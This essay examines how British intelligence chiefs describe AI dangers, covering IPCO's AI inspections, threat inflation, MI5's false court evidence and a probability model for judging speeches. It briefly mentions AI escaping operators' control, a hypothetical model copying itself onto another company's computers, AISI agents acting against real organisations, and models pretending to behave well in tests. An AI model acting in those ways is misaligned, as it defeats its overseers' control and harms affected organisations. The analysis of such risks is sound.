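The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, has published more about how his office (IPCO) will inspect AI than about what it has found. In 2024 IPCO defined which systems it would examine, including tools that help to write warrant applications, analyse the data obtained or decide when to delete it. Ordinary office software with a built-in AI feature can also count. The inspectors are particularly interested in whether AI makes intrusion faster, deeper or larger in scale.

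They now use this framework in inspections, and independent technology experts joined some of the 2024 inspections at MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. But the annual report contains no assessment of any particular AI tool, no count of systems in use, no error rates, and no information on whether any tool led to a breach of the rules. Leveson promised an update in his report for 2025, but in August 2026 the newest report on IPCO's *Annual Reports* page was the one for 2024.

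His office has to do this extra work on a 2025/26 budget of £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. It also reduced the number of Judicial Commissioners from 15 to 13 and the days each one works from 90 a year to 80, which cuts their total time by 23%. IPCO said this would not reduce its authorisation service. But AI experts are expensive, and Leveson said in IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report* that overseeing AI demanded "greater technical expertise".

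The law now exempts information from or about IPCO from freedom of information requests, so journalists have fewer ways to get the missing information. Leveson said he still intended to be as open as he could. In December 2025, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC, 2025) welcomed the first signs of action on the "long-standing inadequacy" of its own resources and remit.

### Does wanting AI change how the chiefs describe its dangers?

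The agencies have an obvious reason to describe AI as dangerous in other people's hands and safe in their own. McCallum's 2025 speech does this to some extent. In his examples, MI5's software found a gun or an assassination plot, while terrorists and hostile states used AI to do harm. He didn't mention the innocent people whose photographs or messages the software might pick out.

In its 2021 paper, GCHQ discussed bias, unexplained results and intrusion in its own systems at length, but it did not treat loss of control as a present danger. It described machines with general intelligence, like the murderous robot in the film *Ex Machina*, as "firmly the stuff of science fiction" for now. GCHQ was probably repeating a common view rather than playing down a danger in something it wanted to use. Babuta and colleagues had written the year before that experts widely expected such machines to be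 many decades away, if they were possible at all.

Warnings about losing control of AI are a better test of whether self-interest shapes what the chiefs say, because an AI agent that evades its operators could belong to MI5 as easily as to Russia. This danger does not support the argument for lighter rules on data, and it might lead people to want tighter rules on the agencies' own systems. McCallum and Metreweli both raised it, although their services use AI and want to use more of it. GCHQ's directors have said less about it, which is more consistent with self-interest.

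The agencies could answer some of the suspicion by publishing their failures. MI5 could say how many false alarms it gets for each useful lead without revealing whom it is watching. AISI, which also depends on public trust, disclosed in August 2026 that AI agents in its tests had acted against real organisations.

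## What a public speech can show about an agency's private view

MI5, MI6 and GCHQ send ministers secret papers, so outsiders have to infer the services' private views on AI from what their heads say in public. On a few other subjects the private view later came out, and readers can compare it with what officials said at the time.

### Three cases where the private view came out

In September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. It drew on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee, where the intelligence agencies and senior officials agree assessments. Blair wrote in the foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Six months earlier the committee had privately described its intelligence on these weapons as "sporadic and patchy". Lord Butler, who reviewed the intelligence in 2004,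 concluded that the dossier went to the outer limits of what was available and may have made the intelligence seem firmer than it was.

In the second case, Sir Andrew Parker, then head of MI5, accused the Russian government of spreading a "fog of lies" in a speech in Berlin in May 2018. When Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) asked MI5 for written evidence on Russian interference in the 2016 Brexit referendum, MI5 at first sent six lines. In its report, published in 2020, the committee complained that nobody had produced an assessment of the matter. MI5 may well have been right about Russia in general, but Parker's strong language did not show how much work the government had done on the referendum question.

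The public warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine were more accurate. From late 2021 American and British officials said that Russia was preparing to invade, and in January 2022 the Foreign Office named a Ukrainian politician whom the Kremlin was considering as a leader in Kyiv. Some allied governments doubted the warnings, but Russia invaded on 24 February.

The Ukraine warnings were specific and could be checked within a short time, so the public soon learned whether to believe them. Most of the chiefs' statements about AI are not specific and cannot be checked so soon.

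### Reasons to believe a chief

A head of service has specialists to check a draft and can see secret reports that would contradict a careless claim. Speeches are also revised late in the drafting process. The BBC understood that McCallum changed his October 2025 speech to cover the Manchester synagogue attack and the collapsed China spy case. He still included AI despite having more urgent subjects to cover, which suggests he thought it mattered.

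A chief also has a reputation to protect. McCallum relied on his in October 2026, when he said his "adrenaline thresholds are set pretty high", according to Khanna. If he keeps warning of things that don't happen, ministers will listen less. But that risk gives him little reason to be careful about a danger with no date, because nobody can show that he was wrong.

Access to secrets helps more on some subjects than others. MI5 may know what a terrorism suspect typed into a chatbot, which hardly anyone outside the service can know, but it has no similar advantage on the risk of humans losing control of AI.

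### Reasons for caution

In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson examine governments that know another country is breaking international rules but keep quiet because the details would expose their sources. Ofek Riemer argues in *Politics Is Not Everything* (2021) that when governments do publish intelligence, they do so partly for domestic political reasons and also to influence events abroad.

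A speech can sound weaker than the agency's private view because the chief fears exposing sources. Suppose an agent in a foreign laboratory tells MI6 that a model there has copied itself to another company's computers. If only six people know about it, the chief cannot mention it without endangering the agent. She might say only that AI "may" escape control, which someone with no information could also say.

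Other motives can make a speech sound stronger than the agency's private view. A service that competes for funding gains from warning about new threats, and a chief who wants to recruit agents has reason to stress how much agents matter. Ministers may want support for a policy. A chief who wants to deter attackers may also exaggerate how much the service can detect. A would-be attacker who hears that MI5 has caught people using AI may avoid chatbots, even if MI5 has caught very few.

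Threat inflation means making a danger seem greater or more urgent than the evidence justifies. Phythian notes in his article for Centrum Balticum that each generation since 1945 has thought its world more dangerous than the last, so a chief who calls the threats unprecedented is following a long tradition.

Chaim Kaufmann's *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), a study of the American debate before the Iraq war, gives four signs of threat inflation. One is a claim that disinterested experts would find implausible. Many scientists with nothing to gain from MI5's budget take loss of control seriously, so it does not meet that test. Another sign is a habit of assuming the worst about unrelated questions. In October 2026 McCallum played down the effect of Russian trolls, so he does not have that habit, at least in public.

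Kaufmann also looks for double standards in judging evidence. The chiefs are more open to criticism on this point, because they tend to describe AI as useful in their own hands and dangerous in other people's. His last sign is circular reasoning, in which a lack of evidence for a threat becomes proof that the enemy hides it well. A worried official could easily make this mistake about AI by saying that a model that behaved well in a test was only pretending. No test result could then reassure anyone. None of the three heads has argued this way in the main speeches.

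### When MI5 gave courts false evidence

The strongest reason to doubt what MI5 says about itself is a case unrelated to AI, involving a neo-Nazi known as X who worked for MI5 as an agent. His former partner, known as Beth, accused him of abusing her, and the BBC reported that he had attacked her with a machete. When the BBC sought to broadcast a programme about him, the Attorney General went to court to restrict it.

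MI5 normally refuses to confirm or deny that anyone is an agent. It told the courts in sworn evidence that it had kept to this policy with X. But one of its officers had told a BBC journalist that X was an agent, as ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* explains. The journalist therefore knew the evidence was false.

The High Court dealt with MI5's false evidence in *HM Attorney General v BBC; R (Beth) v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2 July 2025). The BBC's *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence* quotes the judges as saying that the truth seemed to have been "extracted from, not volunteered by, MI5". In this one case, MI5 had misled two branches of the High Court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, security-cleared barristers and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The commissioner's office, IPCO, also inspects how MI5 uses AI.

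On 30 July the Investigatory Powers Tribunal gave its own judgment, *Beth v Security Service* (2025), and formally asked IPCO to investigate, according to IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office* (2025). In September the Prime Minister directed IPCO to investigate, according to the Centre for Women's Justice's *Survivor of abuse by MI5 agent wins damages settlement*.

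McCallum said in his October 2025 speech that the courts had "justly criticised" MI5. The service settled Beth's claim in March 2026 without admitting liability. In a statement from MI5 (2026), McCallum apologised to her for "mistakes", "incorrect evidence" and poor record keeping. After IPCO's report came out in July, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight.

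ABC News used the word "lying" in its headline, whereas McCallum described errors. Either explanation is worrying for someone reading the service's speeches, which are not given under oath. If officers lied, the service was willing to deceive a court, and if they made mistakes, its checks failed even on sworn evidence that lawyers had prepared.

The case is most relevant to claims about MI5's own conduct that outsiders cannot check, such as a promise that a human always reviews what its software finds. It is less relevant to warnings about AI companies' models, because those companies, AISI and independent researchers can contradict MI5 if it is wrong. The case makes "MI5 would never say so if it weren't true" a poor argument for believing McCallum's claim that MI5 had caught terrorists using AI, though it does not show that he invented them.

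### Four kinds of claim

Readers can learn more from a speech by sorting its claims before deciding how much to believe. The chiefs' claims about AI fall into four groups.

An observed case is something the speaker says has happened. One example is McCallum's statement that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI. Al-Monitor reports a vaguer one from Metreweli, who said in Doha that people were using AI to "accelerate conflict and drive mistrust". Details make such a claim stronger. McCallum gave no figure for terrorists who used AI, but in the same October 2026 speech he said operations connected to Iran had led to more than 50 arrests in the UK, according to Reuters. A journalist could try to match that figure with police announcements and court records.

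An assessment is a judgement about what is happening or will happen, such as Metreweli's forecast of a period of cyber disruption. It is most useful with a date and a probability, which the NCSC's analysts usually give but the chiefs do not. When speakers raise a possibility, they claim only that something "may" or "could" happen. This shows that they think the subject is worth raising, but gives almost no indication of how likely the event is.

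Metreweli's request for testing before release is not a factual claim, so it cannot be evidence of danger by itself. She presumably had a reason for making it, but that reason may have been government policy.

Some phrases are hard to classify, such as Metreweli's "imminent recursive self-improvement". It is fairest to treat this one as an assessment, because "imminent" is a judgement about timing. But it is a weak assessment, because she did not define what was imminent.

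Changes in wording from year to year can show a change in an agency's view if the speeches are otherwise similar. McCallum gave his 2025 and 2026 threat updates in the same hall at the same time of year, so any stronger wording in the second is probably deliberate. Differences between Moore's statements in 2025 and Metreweli's in 2026 are harder to interpret, because they could come from a change of view at MI6 or from the change of chief.

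### The main speeches, 2020 to 2026

The word counts below come from official texts. An asterisk marks an entry based on extracts, summaries or press reports, which can't be used for word counts because reporters pick the most striking lines.

| Speech | Words on AI and share of text | Misuse or loss of control | Type of claim about danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCallum, October 2020* | None in a long summary | Neither | None |
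| Fleming, April 2021* | Brief mention | Neither; rivals' control of technology | Assessment, about technology in general |
| McCallum, July 2021 | None (0%) | Neither | None |
| Moore, November 2021* | Named among technologies that rivals want to master | Misuse, by implication | Assessment |
| McCallum, July 2022 | Two mentions (under 1%) | Theft of research | Assessment |
| Fleming, October 2022* | Hardly any | Neither; rivals' control of technology | Assessment, about technology in general |
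| McCallum, November 2022 | None by name (0%) | Neither | None |
| Moore, July 2023* | A substantial theme | Misuse by hostile states | Assessment |
| McCallum at Stanford, October 2023 | About 80 on dangers and 160 on uses, in a panel discussion | Misuse | Possibility |
| Keast-Butler, May 2024* | A main theme | Misuse | Observed, without cases |
| McCallum, October 2024* | One mention in a detailed summary | Neither | None |
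| Moore, September 2025* | A few passing mentions | Neither | None |
| McCallum, October 2025 | About 290 (11%) | Both; about 130 words (5%) on loss of control | Misuse observed; loss of control possible |
| Metreweli, December 2025* | Several short passages | Misuse | Possibility |
| Keast-Butler, May 2026* | A main theme | Misuse | Observed; appeal |
| McCallum, October 2026* | A main theme | Both | Misuse observed and possible; AI as an adversary possible |
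| Metreweli, December 2026* | A main theme | Both | Observed, assessment, possibility and appeal |

The table leaves out a lecture McCallum gave at Glasgow University in June 2023. According to MI5 (2023), he talked about how the service uses maths and data science to detect threats, so the lecture's main subject was MI5's own tools.

The chiefs mentioned loss of control in only three of the 17 speeches, all since October 2025, and none of them described a case that their own service had observed. Everything they said they had seen involved people using AI, or software flaws that AI had found. This suggests that the services have seen misuse happen but worry about loss of control for other reasons, such as AISI's tests and what the companies have told them.

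Word counts are a crude measure. McCallum's 130 words on loss of control would take about a minute to say, but they received more attention than the other 160 words on AI. The counts also depend on the occasion, since a chief who accepts an invitation to discuss technology will naturally say more about it. The record is also small. MI5's list of news and speeches has only 11 entries between March 2024 and March 2026. Two are threat updates, and several concern exhibitions, anniversaries or the service's badge.

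### Acts that cost something

Governments can easily say things they don't mean, so researchers who study how they signal their intentions look for acts that an insincere government would be less likely to take. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways to make a signal more credible. A leader can tie their hands by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or sink costs by spending money they will not get back.

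McCallum's 2025 statement that MI5 was "on the case" committed him slightly to acting, because journalists could ask a year later what the service had done. The AI Threat Assessment Centre was a stronger signal of the agency's private view, because it uses people and money that MI5 could use elsewhere.

How much stronger this makes the evidence depends on the group's size, which MI5 has not published. Ten staff at £100,000 each would cost £1 million a year, less than a thousandth of the several billion pounds the government spends on the three services. A staff of 200 would be a serious commitment. MI5 also announces new centres fairly readily. In the October 2025 speech, McCallum launched an Intervention Centre of Expertise for cases involving adolescents or mental illness, the BBC reported.

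McCallum has given a better example of a risky choice. The Guardian's *MI5 forced to 'pare back' counter-terrorism work due to rogue states* describes a recorded interview, obtained by *The Times*, in which he said the service had "finite" resources and had made "uncomfortable choices". It had cut the share of its capacity devoted to terrorism so it could deal with hostile states. If MI5 had then missed a terrorist, the public would have blamed it. A service that takes such a risk almost certainly believes what it says about hostile states.

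No chief has described a similar sacrifice for AI. If MI5 moved experienced investigators from Iranian plots to AI, that would suggest serious private concern. So would one of the services giving up a model it found useful for fear that the model might act without permission, or a large rise in staff with technical skills, especially if the rise continued after news coverage had faded.

### What other official documents add

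The most useful comparison dates from 26 October 2023, nine days after the Stanford meeting, when Rishi Sunak published several papers on the risks of AI. He said they included an assessment by the intelligence community. One of the papers, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, judged that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones up to 2025. It dealt mainly with crime, cyber attacks, disinformation and help with weapons.

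McCallum had concentrated on the same kinds of danger at Stanford, so his speech was probably a fair guide to the written view at the time. The Government Office for Science discussed loss of control in a longer-term paper and found too little evidence to rule out that future AI could pose an existential threat. McCallum's 2025 warning about loss of control was new for a head of MI5, but the government had written about the subject two years earlier.

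The National Risk Register is a public version of a classified assessment that the government uses to plan for emergencies. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each acute risk, such as a flu pandemic or a cyber attack on the electricity grid, and score its likelihood and impact. The likelihood bands range from under 0.2% to over 25%, measured over two years for malicious risks and five years for the others.

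The 2023 edition of the register listed AI as a "chronic" risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and did not score it. In 2025 the Cabinet Office moved chronic risks to a separate document. The lack of a score does not mean officials thought the danger was small. An AI that escapes control is hard to fit into the register because there is no agreed worst case to score, and officials would have to decide whether a system that attacks without being told to counts as malicious. If a future edition included loss of control as an acute risk, readers would learn more from its place on the chart than from another speech.

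Members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) see secret material and question the agency heads in private. The Prime Minister can require them to leave sensitive passages out of their reports, which mark the omissions with asterisks. The six lines show how much the committee can add, since no speech would have revealed them.

But the committee's main inquiries between 2020 and 2025 covered subjects such as Russia, right-wing terrorism, China and Iran, not AI. Phythian says its relations with the agencies and the government have been strained in recent years. The three agency heads gave evidence to it on television in November 2013, but televised sessions have not become regular.

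American legislators have more material for judging what their agencies think. In *Opening Statement As Delivered*, Gabbard (2026) presented the intelligence community's annual threat assessment to a Senate committee on 18 March 2026, alongside the directors of the CIA, the FBI and two other agencies. Politicians can shape a document like this too, but anyone can compare one year's written text with the next, and senators can ask the agency heads what a sentence means.

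### How far a speech should change someone's mind

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a service privately rates loss of control of AI a serious near-term risk, and the service's head then warns about it in a speech. The head might include such a warning in 60% of speeches if the service held that view, and in 30% if it did not, perhaps because ministers liked the subject. On those numbers, the warning should raise the person's estimate from 30% to about 46%.

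Out of 100 such services, 30 would hold the view, and 18 of those would give the warning. Of the 70 that did not hold it, 21 would give the warning. So 18 of the 39 warnings, or about 46%, would come from services that were privately worried.

The service then opens a new centre, which is four times as likely if it holds the view. The quickest way to do the sum is with odds:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the view is held

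The starting odds are 30 to 70. Multiplying by two for the speech and by four for the centre gives odds of 240 to 70, or a probability of about 77%.

| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 to 70 | 30% |
| A speech twice as likely if the view is held | 60 to 70 | 46% |
| A centre four times as likely if the view is held | 240 to 70 | 77% |

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Someone who started at 10% would end at about 47% after the same speech and centre. The factor of four is also high for MI5's real centre, which deals with both terrorists' use of AI and AI as a danger in itself, because MI5 might have opened it only to deal with terrorists. If the centre were one and a half times as likely instead of four, the original starting figure would rise to only about 56%.

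A speech that leaves out the warning is also evidence. With the same 60% and 30%, it would lower the starting figure from 30% to about 20%. GCHQ's director did not mention loss of control at Bletchley Park in May 2026, but she had other reasons to avoid it, such as her plan to use AI agents for national defence, so her silence should lower a reader's estimate by less than ten points.

### Why two warnings may be worth little more than one

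Doubling the odds again for each further official who gives a warning would be right only if each had decided separately what to say, based on separate evidence. With that doubling, five speeches would raise 30% to 93%, even without counting a new centre as evidence.

Suppose instead that Downing Street wants a week of announcements on AI and asks a second chief to repeat the first one's warning. If she would agree regardless of what her service privately thought, her speech adds no evidence and the figure stays at 77%. Treating the speech as independent evidence would wrongly raise the figure to 87%.

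Most real cases fall between these. If there were an 80% chance that the second chief would follow the agreed line, and she otherwise decided as the first chief had, she would give the warning 92% of the time if the agency held the view and 86% of the time if it did not. Her speech would then raise the probability that the agency holds the view from 77% to only about 79%.

Burnham and Metreweli made nearly the same proposals within a week of each other, so their statements may not be independent. McCallum's October 2025 warning is more useful as separate evidence because it came much earlier, before Burnham's campaign.

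Even officials who never discuss their speeches with each other may rely on the same information. MI5 and MI6 both learn about advanced models from AISI and a few companies. If AISI misread a test, both chiefs could repeat the error in good faith. A third British speech would therefore be much weaker evidence than a warning from a service that had run its own tests on different models, or a candid remark that no official had planned to publish, like the one in the recording *The Times* obtained.
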